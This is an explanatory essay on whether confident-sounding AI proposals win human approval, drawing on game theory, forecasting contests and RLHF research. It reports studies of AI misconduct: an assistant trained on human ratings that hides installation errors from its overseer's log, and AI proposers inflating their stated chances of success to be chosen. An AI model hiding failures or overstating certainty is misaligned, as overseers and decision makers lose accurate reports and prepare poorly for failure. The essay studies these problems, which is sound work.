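# Does sounding confident help AI proposers win human approval?

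## What confidence means when proposals compete

People often have to choose among answers, forecasts or plans that others propose, usually before anyone knows which will turn out best. How confident each proposal sounds is one of the few things they can go on. More and more of these proposals now come from AI systems, which produce them cheaply and in large numbers.

Suppose a hospital wants to move its patient records to new software over a weekend, and its operations manager has to choose on Thursday between plans from two AI systems. The plans differ in detail, but each has a 60% chance of finishing by Monday morning. One comes with the statement "This will work," and the other with "This has about a 60% chance of working."

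The two plans have the same chance of success, so picking the first doesn't lower her odds. But if she believes it can't fail, she may not bother to print paper charts and keep the old system running, as she would if she expected a 40% chance of failure. The equal chances also keep the example simple. If the second plan had a 70% chance and was honestly described as "about 70%", choosing the more confident proposal would lower her chance of success by ten percentage points. The two AI systems here are *proposers* and the manager is the *judge*. A human advisor can also be a proposer, and a model that stands in for a person can be a judge.

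### Many plans, one choice

Having some systems generate options while someone else chooses is close to how people already use chatbots. In *The Open Agency Model*, Eric Drexler argues that the same arrangement suits much larger jobs, such as building a factory or developing a drug. He contrasts it with an older picture in AI safety research, in which a single agent has its own goals, makes plans that outsiders may be unable to read, and acts on them. In his alternative, a person prompts several generative models with a goal, and perhaps a budget and a rough sketch of an acceptable plan. The models produce many different plans, and independent critics compare and evaluate them and help select one. Task-specific agents then carry out the plan in increments, under schedules and budgets, while separate monitors check progress and guide revisions. Drexler states that one very capable model could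 fill any or all of these roles. His everyday example is travel planning, where the system's only action is to make the reservations.

Much of the appeal is that a person can read a plan and turn it down. Most of what the models generate goes unused, which Drexler treats as routine. This makes selection a contest, even if nobody set one up. The judge has only a description of each plan to work from, and Drexler suggests that a poorly explained plan is a good candidate for rejection. That seems a sensible rule for humans who read machine-written plans, but it means the judge is partly grading the write-up, including its statement of the plan's chance of success. Drexler does not discuss how that statement should read; he relies on the independent critics and the monitoring to deal with bad plans.

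Approval has to come before the outcome here, because the judge is deciding which plan to carry out. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, build a formal account around this ordering. They point out that the usefulness of advice often lies outside the text of the advice, in what happens after somebody acts on it. A person who rates the advice on the spot is therefore rating a prediction. They call the value that the person expects at that moment the *foresight value*, which in simplified notation is

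$$V_{\text{foresight}} = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim b(\cdot \mid z)}\left[\,EU(s, z)\,\right]$$

Here $z$ is the person's state of mind after reading the AI's output, $b$ is what the person then believes about the state of the world $s$, and $EU$ is how well things can be expected to go from there. Because the output shapes $z$, it also shapes the belief on which the rating is based. If the hospital's move scores 1 when it works and 0 when it fails, the foresight value is the manager's own estimate of the chance that it will work. If "This will work" raises that estimate from 60% to 85%, her approval rises by the same amount, even though nothing about the servers has changed. A *hindsight* rating replaces the belief with the actual result, or with the result of a simulation that isn't given the proposer's wording, so the wording can't affect it.

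Plans are harder to judge in hindsight than most advice. The rejected plan never runs, so nobody learns whether it would have done better. The chosen plan may take months. Carrying it out in increments, as Drexler describes, brings in evidence early, but if monitors keep revising the plan, it may be unclear by the end whether the original claim came true.

### Sounding sure and claiming a high chance

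"Confidence" in ordinary English covers at least two properties of a proposal, which are easy to confuse. *Confident manner* is tone and wording that sound sure. *Stated certainty* is the probability or range that the proposer attaches to the claim, whether in numbers or in words like "likely". A proposer can change either one without changing the other. Both are separate from accuracy, which depends on what happens. The table applies these distinctions to four sentences about the hospital's plan.

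| Sentence | Manner | Stated certainty | Compared with the real 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| "This will work." | sure | 100%, taken literally | 40 points too high |
| "I am confident the chance is 60%." | sure | 60% | matches |
| "I'm not sure, but I'd say 60%." | unsure | 60% | matches |
| "I'm not sure, but I'd say 95%." | unsure | 95% | 35 points too high |

The statement "I am confident the chance is 60%" is coherent, though it can look like a contradiction. You might give a fair coin a 50% chance of landing heads, and a start-up you have never heard of a 50% chance of surviving the year. You would defend the coin's figure against anyone, but you would drop the start-up's as soon as somebody showed you its accounts. The statement can mean that the 60% is like the coin's 50%, based on good evidence and unlikely to change.

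*ICD 203*, the directive on analytic standards from the US Office of the Director of National Intelligence, separates expressions of likelihood from expressions of an analyst's confidence. It defines "likely" as 55–80%, "very likely" as 80–95%, and its strongest term, "almost certain", as 95–99%. "This will work" is stronger than anything on the scale. The honest 60% would be written as "likely", and so would a 79% chance, so a reader who saw only the word couldn't tell them apart. According to the National Intelligence University, agencies base confidence levels mainly on the quality of the sourcing, and some also weigh the assumptions, the difficulty of the question and the potential for deception. Its research brief adds that when one sentence contained both a likelihood and a confidence level, senior readers asked questions that showed they were confused. If professional readers of forecasts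 have trouble separating the two, a hospital manager might as well.

A percentage can describe either the world or the speaker's state of mind. Løhre and Teigen (2016), in *There is a 60% probability, but I am 70% certain*, call the first external certainty ("there is a 60% probability") and the second internal certainty ("I am 60% certain"). They studied how lay people interpret statements worded each way, including estimates of how long a task will take, which make up much of a plan.

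An experiment that compares "I'm certain this will work" with "I'm not sure, it might work" changes both the speaker's manner and the stated certainty, so researchers can't tell which change caused any difference in the results. To isolate manner, researchers keep the claim fixed and compare a *plain statement* of it with versions that add a *hedge*, such as "I'm not sure, but", or a *strengthener*, such as "I'm certain that". To isolate stated certainty, they keep the manner fixed and change the forecast. In Celia Gaertig and Joseph Simmons's advice experiments, which Chicago Booth's *Why Uncertain Advice Might Be Better Than Overconfidence* describes, the uncertain advice used a probability, a range of outcomes or a non-numerical phrase.

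### When certainty is too high

A single claim gives little evidence of whether a proposer's stated certainty is too high, so judging that takes a record of many claims. If a proposer gives each of ten forecasts a 60% chance and six come true, its stated certainty matches its results, and it is *calibrated*. If it had given each a 90% chance and six had come true, it would be *overconfident* by 30 points. But a proposer whose true rate is 60% will get exactly six of ten right only about a quarter of the time, and anywhere from four to eight right about nine times in ten, so telling a true rate of 60% from one of 70% takes far more than ten forecasts.

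A judge wants more than calibration from a proposer. A proposer who knows only that six plans in ten succeed, and so gives every plan a 60% chance, is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help the judge choose between them. A useful proposer is calibrated and also gives different plans different chances, such as 90% for some and 30% for others. When a proposer like that sounds surer about one plan, the judge should probably choose it, so favoring confidence is not always a mistake. Psychologists call treating confidence as a sign of knowledge the confidence heuristic. How well it works depends on how closely the proposers' confidence tracks their accuracy.

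Overconfidence itself comes in several forms, which researchers long treated as one. Moore and Healy (2008), in *The Trouble With Overconfidence*, separate three of them, with a ten-question quiz as the running example:

- *Overestimation* is thinking you did better than you did. A student believes that she got five answers right and got three.
- *Overplacement* is thinking that you did better than others when you did not. A student guesses that her score was the best in the class, and half the class beat her.
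- *Overprecision* is being too sure that your belief is accurate. A hundred students are each at least 90% sure that they scored below five, and twenty of them scored above it.

The students in the overprecision example are pessimistic about their scores but still too sure of their estimates. Overprecision means leaving too little room for being wrong, in either direction, and it is the kind of overconfidence that matters most when proposals compete. Overplacement also matters, since a proposer may claim that its plan beats the others, but a judge who can see several proposals has some way to check this.

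Moore and Healy point out that when a single claim is either right or wrong, overestimation and overprecision are the same error. If you are too sure that you answered a question correctly, you are both overrating your performance and being too certain. The same applies to saying "This will work" about a plan that either succeeds or fails, because overstating its chance of success means being too certain of it. The two errors can be distinguished when the plan makes claims about quantities. A proposer might give the cost as "between 9 and 11 million" when the evidence supports only "between 7 and 13 million". The midpoint is fine, but the range is too narrow.

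Moore and Healy's definitions concern what people believe, but a judge sees only what a proposer states. A human consultant who says "this will work" to get a contract might sincerely believe it or might privately think the chance is 60%, and the record of results would look the same either way. It is hard even to say what a language model's private estimate would be, although researchers can ask for a probability when the answer has no consequences and compare it with what the model writes when it is trying to win approval. Here, "overconfidence" means stating more certainty than the record of results supports, whether or not the proposer is sincere.

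### How approval becomes a training signal

Human approval has already shaped many AI proposers before the judge in the hospital sees a plan. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, trains a language model to produce responses that people are likely to prefer. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes three steps. First, developers train a model to follow instructions. Second, they collect *preference data* by showing people two or more responses to the same prompt and recording which one each person chooses. Some of this data comes from paid raters and some from ordinary users, as when ChatGPT shows two answers side by side or when visitors to Arena, a public comparison site, choose between answers from two anonymous models. The developers use the data to train a *reward model*, which gives any response a single score $r$. The usual version assumes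 that the chance of a person preferring response $i$ to response $j$ depends only on the gap between their scores, $P(i > j) = 1/(1 + e^{-(r_i - r_j)})$, so equal scores mean an even chance and a one-point lead means about a 73% chance. Training adjusts the scores to fit the recorded choices as closely as possible. Finally, the language model writes many responses, the reward model scores them, and further training makes the high-scoring kind more likely.

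That procedure doesn't require checking answers against the facts. As Lambert notes, the chosen response is often just better than the alternative shown, and every response in a comparison may be wrong. If raters tended to pick the response that sounded more confident, the reward model would learn to score confidence highly, and the language model would drift towards it. The same could happen if raters were picking accurate responses and those happened to sound more confident. Developers couldn't tell which had happened from the preference data alone. RLHF is now one part of a longer training process that includes problems, such as those in mathematics, whose answers a program can verify. But a program can't verify a forecast in advance, such as a claim on Thursday that a hospital's records will be in place on Monday.

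### Three questions and the evidence each needs

To test whether judges prefer the more confident of two equally accurate proposals, a researcher has to hold content and accuracy fixed and change only the manner or only the stated certainty. Large records of real choices provide plenty of data, but the more confident answer in them may also be better or longer. An analysis has to adjust for those differences before it can attribute a preference to confidence.

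Only proposers' behavior can show whether competition makes them claim more certainty than they have. A preference for confidence among judges would give proposers a motive to inflate their claims, but it would not show that they do. Proposers might also inflate their claims because they expect judges to be persuaded, even if judges aren't. Studies should test the same proposer on the same task with and without a rival, and compare its stated certainty with its results in each condition. For AI systems, studies can also compare a model before and after training on approval. Formal models can help identify when inflating a claim benefits the proposer.

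Testing whether either effect lasts once the outcomes are known requires repeated rounds, in which judges see how earlier proposals turned out before choosing again, and proposers stand to lose something when a claim fails. The number of rounds matters a lot. If the manager picks "This will work" and the plan's real chance of success is 60%, the claim will look justified three times in five. Over ten such plans, the chance that all succeed is about 1 in 165, so a judge with a long record would almost certainly catch the exaggeration. We may therefore learn little about plans from quick quizzes, where the right answer appears within seconds. Researchers have to follow plans to the end, and ideally carry out some of those the judge rejected.

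## What formal models predict about inflated claims

A judge who follows the more confident of two proposers may be acting sensibly. Suppose half of all plans have an 80% chance of success and half have a 40% chance, and proposers sound confident only about the better kind. A judge who can't assess the plans herself should then choose the one whose proposer sounds confident. Now suppose half of the proposers with weak plans start sounding confident too. The success rate among the confident proposals falls from 80% to 67%, which is still higher than the 40% among the rest. Confidence stops helping her only when every proposer with a weak plan sounds confident, because the confident proposals then succeed 60% of the time, the average for all plans.

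Until then she is right to favor confidence, which gives the remaining proposers of weak plans a reason to sound sure too. Economists have built several models of where this process stops. The results depend mostly on how much an inflated claim harms the proposer and whether the judge knows how much inflation to expect.

### When claims cost nothing

Economists call a message *cheap talk* if sending it costs nothing and the receiver can't verify it. Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, gave the standard analysis. A better-informed sender sends a message, and a receiver then takes an action that affects them both. Crawford and Sobel showed that in equilibrium, where neither side can gain by changing its behavior alone, the sender reveals only which of several ranges the truth lies in. (Kono and Kandori (2021) found incorrect statements in the proof and supplied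 a correct version. The theorem stands.)

The hospital example, with invented numbers, shows where the ranges come from. Suppose a plan's chance of success is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100%. The manager does best when her estimate is accurate, while the AI system does best when it is 10 points too high. Each side's loss grows with the square of the estimate's distance from that side's ideal. The system therefore can't credibly report an exact figure. If she believed whatever number she read, the system would add 10 points, so she would subtract 10, and the system would then have reason to add more.

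The system can credibly send two vague messages, "under 30%" and "over 30%". The manager takes the first to mean 15% on average and the second to mean 65%. A system whose plan has exactly a 30% chance would like her to believe 40%, which is 25 points from either estimate, so it has no reason to prefer either message. It does better sending the low message if its plan is worse than that, and the high message if its plan is better. Both messages are therefore truthful, but the manager can't tell a 35% plan from a 95% plan. If the system wanted her estimate to be only 5 points too high, its messages could distinguish three ranges. If it wanted her estimate to be 25 points or more too high, she could learn nothing from its messages.

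A proposer that only wants approval is worse than any of these cases, because it wants the manager's estimate to be as high as possible, whatever the truth is. If some phrase raised her estimate, every proposer would use it, and it would stop raising her estimate. Game theorists call the result a *babbling equilibrium*. Every proposal might contain the sentence "This will work," and reading them would not change the manager's beliefs.

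### Inflation that fools nobody

Cheap talk is an extreme case, since exaggerating usually has some downside for the speaker, even if it is only an awkward meeting afterwards. Bengt Holmström's *Managerial Incentive Problems* is about workers and their wages, but its logic also applies to inflated claims. In his model, a worker's output is the sum of ability, effort and luck. The employer sees only the total and bases the next wage on how able the worker seems. The worker therefore puts in extra effort to look more able. The employer expects this, works out how much extra effort is worth the worker's while, and subtracts it before judging ability.

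In equilibrium the employer's estimate of the worker's ability is right on average, but the worker still can't reduce his effort. If he did, the employer would still subtract the effort she expected and would conclude that he was less able than he is. *Corrigendum to "Managerial Incentive Problems"* (Heinsalu, 2018) corrects some of the mathematics and finds that the results remain qualitatively the same.

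Exaggeration can take the place of effort in this model. Suppose every proposer benefits from adding 20 points to its plan's stated chance of success, and the manager has learned to subtract 20. She correctly reads "80%" as 60%. The proposers end up with the same reputation as if they had been honest, but they still bear any downside of exaggerating. If one proposer with a 60% plan writes "60%", though, she reads it as 40%. She then rejects the plan, or accepts it and prepares for a failure that is less likely than she thinks. She can't distinguish an honest 60% from a 40% plan inflated to 60%, so a proposer doesn't benefit from honesty unless it can prove that it is being honest.

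Widespread inflation is therefore poor evidence that judges are being fooled, and making judges wiser wouldn't necessarily get rid of it.

I would not want to lean too hard on the comforting half of this result, though.

The manager's discount works only if she knows how much padding to expect. If some proposers add 5 points and others add 35, subtracting 20 from everyone favors those who pad the most. Claims also cannot exceed 100%, whereas output in Holmström's model has no upper limit. If everyone adds 20 points up to that limit, proposers will claim 100% for plans with an 80%, 90% or 95% chance of success, and the manager cannot tell these plans apart by subtracting, so she loses the most information about the best plans.

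### Why rivals exaggerate even when someone keeps score

Forecasting contests look like a harder place to exaggerate, because the organizers check every forecast against what happened. Meteorologists worked out in the 1950s how to pay a forecaster so that honesty is her best policy. They used a *proper scoring rule*, a formula whose average payout is highest when she reports what she believes. The common quadratic version pays

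$$R(y, x) = 1 - (y - x)^2$$

where $y$ is the probability she reports and $x$ is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. If she believes that the chance is $p$, her expected payout is $1 - p(1-p) - (y-p)^2$. She can't change the first two terms, and the last one is what she loses by misreporting.

Paying only the top scorer gives forecasters a reason to exaggerate. *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues, 2021) gives an example with two forecasters, one who believes an event has a 0.8 chance of happening and one who believes 0.9. If both are honest, the first scores better only when the event fails to happen, which by her own estimate is 20% of the time. If she instead reports above 0.9, she wins whenever the event happens, or 80% of the time. Reporting 0.95 lowers her expected score by only 0.0225, from 0.84 to 0.8175, and quadruples her chance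 of winning. Her rival can reason the same way, which pushes both reports toward 1.

Most forecasters care about accuracy as well as rank. *Probability Elicitation, Scoring Rules, and Competition Among Forecasters* (Lichtendahl and Winkler, 2007) models two forecasters who each receive a proper score plus a bonus for beating the other. In this model, a competitive forecaster should typically push her reported probabilities toward zero or one. Even a small bonus can make this worthwhile. In the example above, if the first forecaster expects her rival to report 0.9, moving to 0.95 raises her chance of the bonus by 60 percentage points. The move improves her expected total once the bonus is worth about 0.04, on a scale where a perfect score is 1.

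Real contestants reason this way. Witkowski and colleagues cite Andrew Landgraf, who won a 2017 contest on the machine-learning site Kaggle to predict college basketball results. He told Kaggle that he had modeled his competitors' likely submissions as well as the games, then searched for the entry most likely to finish in the prizes. *Efficient Competitions and Online Learning with Strategic Forecasters* (2021) explains more generally that a winner-take-all rule can reward a forecaster for making her score more variable, even if that lowers its average.

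Defenders of such contests often argue that the incentive fades when there are many events. *Hedging and Approximate Truthfulness in Traditional Forecasting Competitions* (2024) calls this folklore and notes that it lacked supporting theoretical analysis. Even if the claim is true, it gives little reassurance to a manager choosing one plan for one weekend.

Witkowski and colleagues prove that no deterministic contest can always make honesty strictly better than every alternative, so they propose choosing the winner by lottery. With two forecasters, each one's chance of winning is one half, plus half the difference between her score and her rival's. In the 0.8 and 0.9 example, the first forecaster has a 50.5% chance of winning if she is honest and 49.4% if she reports 0.95, so exaggerating no longer helps her. A single lottery barely favors the better forecaster, but a version that runs one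 lottery per event is almost certain to select the most accurate forecaster when there are enough events.

### Reputation can push the other way

It would be easy to conclude that anyone who wants to look good will exaggerate. Ottaviani and Sørensen (2006), in *The strategy of professional forecasting*, show that the direction depends on how the audience evaluates forecasters. In their model each forecaster combines public information with private evidence of her own. Suppose the public information points to economic growth of 2%, one forecaster's private evidence points to 4%, and the two are equally reliable. Their formulas then give these forecasts:

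| What the forecaster wants | Weight on her own evidence | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| To be accurate | 0.50 | 3.0% |
| To look well informed to readers who assume that she is honest | 0.25 | 2.5% |
| To win a contest with many rivals who also want to win | 0.62 | 3.2% |

In the second row, readers who assume the forecast is honest can work backwards from a forecast of 3% to private evidence of 4%. But the forecaster thinks growth will probably be close to 3%, so evidence of 4% will probably look poor once the figures arrive. She would rather have readers think her evidence pointed to 3%, so she forecasts 2.5%. Once readers expect this, it stops working, and her forecasts can convey her evidence only more vaguely, much like the ranges in Crawford and Sobel.

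In the contest, the forecaster shares the prize with everyone else who is right. Most of her rivals' forecasts lie close to 2%. If she forecasts a number a little further from 2% than her best guess, she barely lowers her chance of being right, but she would share the prize with fewer people. Because everyone does this, the forecasts spread out. "Exaggeration" here means distance from what people already believe, so it can also apply to a plan's promised cost or completion date.

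In Ottaviani and Sørensen's model, a forecaster who doesn't know how talented she is stays close to the consensus. If she does know, she has a reason to be bold, because better-informed forecasters move further from the consensus, so boldness looks like talent. The most important question for AI proposers therefore seems to me to be whether the proposer has information about its own ability.

A concern for reputation adds to the pressure to inflate if the proposer has a good idea of its own reliability and the judge doesn't. Otherwise, it may restrain the proposer. Ottaviani and Sørensen cite work on human forecasters by Zitzewitz and by Bernhardt and colleagues, who found that forecast errors rise strongly with the forecasts themselves. This means high forecasts tended to be too high, which fits the contest model better than the reputational one.

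Exaggeration can even help a reader who averages many forecasts. Witkowski and colleagues report that *The Wisdom of Competitive Crowds* (Lichtendahl et al., 2013) found this in a model with public and private information, where the simple average of strategic forecasts is more accurate than the simple average of honest ones. In the table's example, if growth turns out to be 4% and the crowd is large, the private evidence averages out to 4%. Honest forecasts still average only 3%, because every forecaster relies partly on the same public information, while contest forecasts average 3.2%. A judge who has to pick one plan can't average, so she doesn't get this benefit from the exaggeration.

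The manager also has to choose a plan before anyone can see how it turns out. A forecaster who reports 0.95 loses the contest if the event doesn't happen, so she takes some risk by exaggerating. A proposer doesn't face that risk, because it has already won when the manager picks its plan.

### When competition brings out the truth

Other economists have reached a much more favorable view of competition by changing one assumption. Kartik, in *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs*, sorts most earlier models into cheap talk, where the sender can say anything, and *verifiable disclosure*, where the sender can withhold information but can't lie. Grossman and Milgrom introduced verifiable-disclosure models in 1981.

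Suppose each AI system has rehearsed the hospital's move ten times on a copy of the records. It can show the manager the log or withhold it, but can't alter it. A system with ten successes will show its log. The manager can then infer that any system that withholds its log had nine successes or fewer, so a system with nine gains by showing its log too. The same reasoning applies to eight successes, then seven, and so on, so only a system with no successes has nothing to gain by showing its log.

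This requires a manager who treats silence as bad news. Milgrom and Roberts argued in 1986 that competition can replace her skepticism. If the rivals have opposed interests and each can prove what the other would rather hide, even a trusting manager learns everything that matters. Gentzkow and Kamenica (2017) studied persuaders who choose what evidence to gather but can't hide the results from the manager, and found that more competition tends to bring out more information.

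The assumption that the judge can check a claim when choosing fails for plans. A rehearsal log records something that happened, but a rival can't produce a document that refutes "This has a 90% chance of working," because the plan hasn't been tried yet. Even the outcome is weak evidence, since a plan that fails might have had a 90% chance. The rivals' interests may not be fully opposed either. If weekend moves of hospital records usually overrun, neither system gains much by mentioning it, because the manager might then postpone the project.

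Still, people can check much of a plan, such as whether the backup restores properly or whether the vendor has staff on call that weekend. The theory gives a good reason to let rivals attack each other's plans on points like these, but much less reason to trust the percentage at the end of a plan.

### Two rivals and one penalty

If nobody can verify the percentage in advance, the obvious alternative is to punish proposers when a confident claim fails. A small calculation with invented numbers illustrates how large the penalty would have to be. No study has fitted it to data.

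Two rivals offer plans that each have a true chance $p$ of success. One claims $r$ and the other claims $s$, and the judge picks the first with probability

$$q = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-k(r-s)}}$$

The number $k$ measures how strongly the judge responds to a difference between the claims. With $k = 10$, equal claims give each rival an even chance, and a claim ten points higher than the rival's wins 73% of the time. Winning is worth 1. If the judge picks a plan and it fails, its proposer pays $L$ times the claim, so a bolder claim costs more when it fails. The first rival's expected payoff is

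$$U(r) = q\,\bigl[1 - (1-p)Lr\bigr]$$

Raising $r$ makes winning more likely but also less valuable. Since $q$ increases with $r$ at the rate $kq(1-q)$, the two effects balance when

$$k\,q(1-q)\,\bigl[1 - (1-p)Lr\bigr] = q(1-p)L$$

In a symmetric equilibrium both rivals make the same claim, so $q = 1/2$. Dividing by $q$ and solving for $r$ gives

$$r^{*} = \frac{1}{(1-p)L} - \frac{2}{k}$$

with the result capped at 0 and 1. The first term is the claim at which the expected penalty would use up the whole value of winning. The second term shows how far short of that point the rivals stop, and it shrinks as the judge becomes more responsive to confidence.

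The table gives the equilibrium claims for $k = 10$. The last column gives the penalty that would make honesty the equilibrium, found by setting $r^{*} = p$.

| True chance | Claim when L = 1 | Claim when L = 2 | Claim when L = 3.125 | L needed for honesty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1 | 0.51 | 0.26 | 2.86 |
| 0.6 | 1 | 1 | 0.60 | 3.125 |
| 0.8 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 5 |

When the true chance is 0.6, a penalty of twice the prize isn't enough to stop both rivals from claiming certainty. Each still wins half the time, but has an expected payoff of 0.10, compared with 0.26 if both were honest. Neither backs down, because a rival who did so alone would do even worse.

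A penalty of $L = 3.125$ leads rivals whose plans have a 0.6 chance of success to claim 0.6, but it makes rivals with a 0.3 chance claim 0.26 and rivals with a 0.8 chance claim certainty. The judge could set the right penalty only if she already knew the true chance, and then she wouldn't need the claims. Proposers must also expect the penalty to be applied when their plans fail. If only half of failures are discovered, a penalty of 3.125 has the effect of one of about 1.56, and rivals with a 0.6 chance go back to claiming certainty. This is a serious problem for plans that take months or that people keep revising.

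A better-designed penalty does help. Suppose the proposer of the chosen plan is penalized by four times the quadratic scoring rule's squared error, whether the plan succeeds or fails. In equilibrium, proposers whose plans have true chances of success of 0.3, 0.6 and 0.8 then claim about 0.38, 0.62 and 0.96. These claims are all somewhat too high because proposers still benefit from being picked, and a higher claim still makes that more likely. But they are closer to the truth overall than the claims under the flat penalty, and the judge can tell the 0.6 plans from the 0.8 plans.

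### Why honest winners disappoint

Even if every proposer is honest, the winner's claim can be too high because of how it was selected. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, analyzed a decision maker who estimates the value of several options, takes the estimates at face value and picks the highest. Each estimate contains some error, and the highest is likely to be an overestimate. The chosen option therefore tends to be worth less than estimated, even if none of the estimates was biased.

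Suppose five plans each have a true 0.6 chance of success, and each proposer reports an honest estimate with an independent, normally distributed error whose standard deviation is 0.1. Any one proposer's estimate averages 0.6, but the highest of the five averages about 0.72, because the largest of five draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.16 standard deviations above the mean. With thirty plans, the highest estimate averages about 0.80. Adding proposers therefore raises the winning claim even though nobody behaves differently, which matters when AI systems can produce dozens of plans.

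Smith and Winkler's example has three options, whose values are estimated with errors of one standard deviation. When the options are equally good, the expected disappointment is 0.85 standard deviations, and it shrinks as their true values move apart. When the true values are one standard deviation apart, the decision maker picks the best option 73% of the time and can expect a disappointment of 0.54, according to a correction Smith and Winkler issued in 2007. The original paper reported a disappointment of 0.22 because of a mistake in the simulation.

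So picking the highest estimate can be a good way to choose, but it is a mistake to believe the number. The 0.72 gives the hospital manager a reason to take that plan, but not to skip printing the paper charts.

The proposers in this example are honest but not calibrated. Their plans succeed 60% of the time whatever they claim, including when they claim 72%. Smith and Winkler recommend adjusting each estimate with Bayesian methods, which pull it toward what is typical for options of that kind. If the true chances of such plans vary around 0.6 with a standard deviation of 0.1, the same as the error, then an estimate of 0.72 should come down halfway, to 0.66. If the true chances don't vary at all, it should come down to 0.6. After a correct adjustment, the winning plan no longer falls short of its estimate on average. But adjusting correctly requires knowing how much the true chances of such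 plans vary and how large the errors are.

Exaggeration is hard to detect from the results of the chosen plans alone. If those plans succeed less often than their proposers claimed, the proposers may have inflated their claims, or the judges may have picked plans whose honest estimates happened to be too high. A researcher can separate these explanations by looking at the claims for all the plans, including the rejected ones.

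### When the judge sees only part of the result

Waiting for the outcome would solve many of these problems if the judge could see it properly. In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) studied what RLHF does when the judge can't see it properly. Their example is an AI assistant that installs software while a person reads a log of its work. The assistant can send error messages where the person won't see them. If she finds nothing in the log about a component, she can't tell whether the assistant skipped it or tried to install it, failed and hid the error.

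Suppose, using invented numbers, that she scores a visible failure at −5 and a skipped installation at 0, and that she suspects a hidden failure only 20% of the time when the log is blank. She will score a blank log at −1 on average. Hiding the error therefore improves the assistant's rating by 4 points whenever the installation fails, and training on her ratings will teach it to hide errors unless doing so lowers its ratings more in other cases.

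Lang and colleagues' general version compares two measures of a sequence of events $\vec{s}$. One is its true value, $G(\vec{s})$. The other, $G_{\text{obs}}(\vec{s})$, is the value that the person expects given only what she observed. They define the overestimation error as

$$E^{+}(\vec{s}) = \max\bigl(0,\; G_{\text{obs}}(\vec{s}) - G(\vec{s})\bigr)$$

and the underestimation error $E^{-}$ in the same way with the two terms reversed. A *policy* is an AI system's way of acting. Averaging $G$ over what a policy does gives its true performance, $J$, and averaging $G_{\text{obs}}$ gives its apparent performance, $J_{\text{obs}}$.

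A policy shows *deceptive inflation* if it appears to perform better than a reference policy and the person overestimates its performance by more on average. It shows *overjustification* if the person underestimates its performance by less than the reference policy's, but it actually performs worse. Lang and colleagues compare overjustification to a doctoral student who spends a whole weekly meeting proving how much work he did, which leaves no time to discuss what to do next.

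Lang and colleagues' main theorem assumes that the same events always produce the same observations. Under this assumption, ordinary RLHF with unlimited comparisons favors the policies that appear to perform best. They prove that if one of these policies is not truly among the best, it must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both when compared with a truly best policy that RLHF would not favor.

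The theorem doesn't imply that RLHF always produces deception. The policy that looks best may also be the best, and a person who is suspicious enough of blank logs won't reward the assistant for hiding errors. But in a second example, a person too readily doubts that a blank log means success, and the assistant learns to produce long logs that she would rather not read.

If the person knew the assistant's exact policy and reasoned perfectly, her ratings would be right on average and the gap between apparent and true performance would disappear. Like Holmström's employer, she would know how much to subtract. Lang and colleagues call this case unrealistic. They also built a correct model of the person's beliefs into the training, which led to the truly best policy in three of four small simulated cases where ordinary RLHF did not. In the fourth, the ratings didn't contain enough information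 to identify what the person wanted.

In all of this, what the person observes depends only on what happened, and the assistant can't just tell her that things went well. Lang and colleagues deliberately exclude that possibility, giving the example of an AI system that manages someone's assets and assures them that the value is rising when it isn't. A proposer that writes "This will work" before the weekend and then reports on how the weekend went would have a chance to mislead her both times.

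## Experiments on choosing between human advisors

Exaggeration helps a proposer only if judges respond to it. The earlier calculation with two rivals and a penalty assumed $k = 10$, where $k$ is how strongly the judge reacts when one claim is more confident than the other. Psychologists have measured something close to $k$ by giving people advice from other people and varying how sure the advice sounds. Their results seem to conflict. In some experiments people prefer an overconfident advisor, and in others they choose the advisor who admits uncertainty, by a wide margin.

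### The overconfident financial advisor

*Intuitive evaluation of likelihood judgment producers* (Price and Stone, 2004) reports three experiments in which college students compared two fictional financial advisors. Each advisor judged how likely each of several stocks was to rise in value. One was reasonably well calibrated, while the other gave more extreme probabilities and was overconfident. In all three experiments, the students tended to prefer the overconfident advisor.

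A hypothetical example shows what was wrong with that choice. Suppose two advisors each predict the direction of ten stocks, and both are right about seven. The calibrated advisor gives every pick a 70% chance of being right, and the overconfident one gives every pick 90%. Clients do equally well following either advisor's picks, but the overconfident advisor's client expects one wrong pick and gets three. Under the quadratic scoring rule, which rewards honest forecasts, the calibrated advisor averages 0.79 per stock and the overconfident one 0.75.

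Price and Stone also looked at why the students made this choice. The students thought the more confident advisor was more knowledgeable. In the third experiment, the advisors' confidence also affected how many judgments the students thought each advisor had gotten *categorically correct*, meaning on the right side of 50%. Students who held these beliefs more strongly were more likely to prefer the confident advisor. Price and Stone included both beliefs in a quantitative model and called the underlying habit a confidence heuristic.

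Without other information, it is reasonable to guess that a more confident advisor knows more. The belief that more confident advisors made more correct judgments is more worrying, because a judge would normally use the number of correct judgments to check that guess. If confidence also biases the judge's estimate of that number, a track record will correct the judge less than it should.

But a preference for bold forecasts is sometimes justified. Palmeira and Heath (2025), in *When less confident forecasts signal more expertise*, cite a 2001 paper by Keren and Teigen whose title refers to lay people's preference for definitive predictions, such as a probability of .90 over one of .70. If both forecasters are calibrated, the one who says 90% averages 0.91 on the quadratic rule, and the one who says 70% averages 0.79. The preference is a mistake only when the higher probability exceeds what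 the forecaster's accuracy warrants, as it did for Price and Stone's overconfident advisor.

### Sounding unsure and giving odds

Both of those financial advisors gave probabilities, but many real advisors just say what will happen. *Do People Inherently Dislike Uncertain Advice?* (Gaertig and Simmons, 2018) reports 11 studies with 4,806 participants that tested whether people want that sort of certainty.

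In the first six studies, participants from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, predicted professional basketball or baseball games on the day of play and earned more for correct predictions. Before each prediction they read advice, supposedly from a different person each time. Gaertig and Simmons took the advice from well-calibrated betting markets, so it was always good. They varied how certain the advice was and, in all but one study, separately varied how sure the advisor sounded. The table lists the results, which come from Chicago Booth and from *Decision-makers don't dislike uncertain advice* (2022), a blog post that quotes the paper at length.

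| Wording | Rating compared with advice that lacked it |
|---|---|
| "I am very confident that …" | higher |
| "I am not sure, but …" | lower |
| "There is a 57% chance that the Cubs will win" | higher |
| "There is about a 57% chance …" | higher |
| "I am X% confident that …" | about the same |
| "The Cubs are more likely to win" | not lower |
| A range of points instead of one number | not lower |
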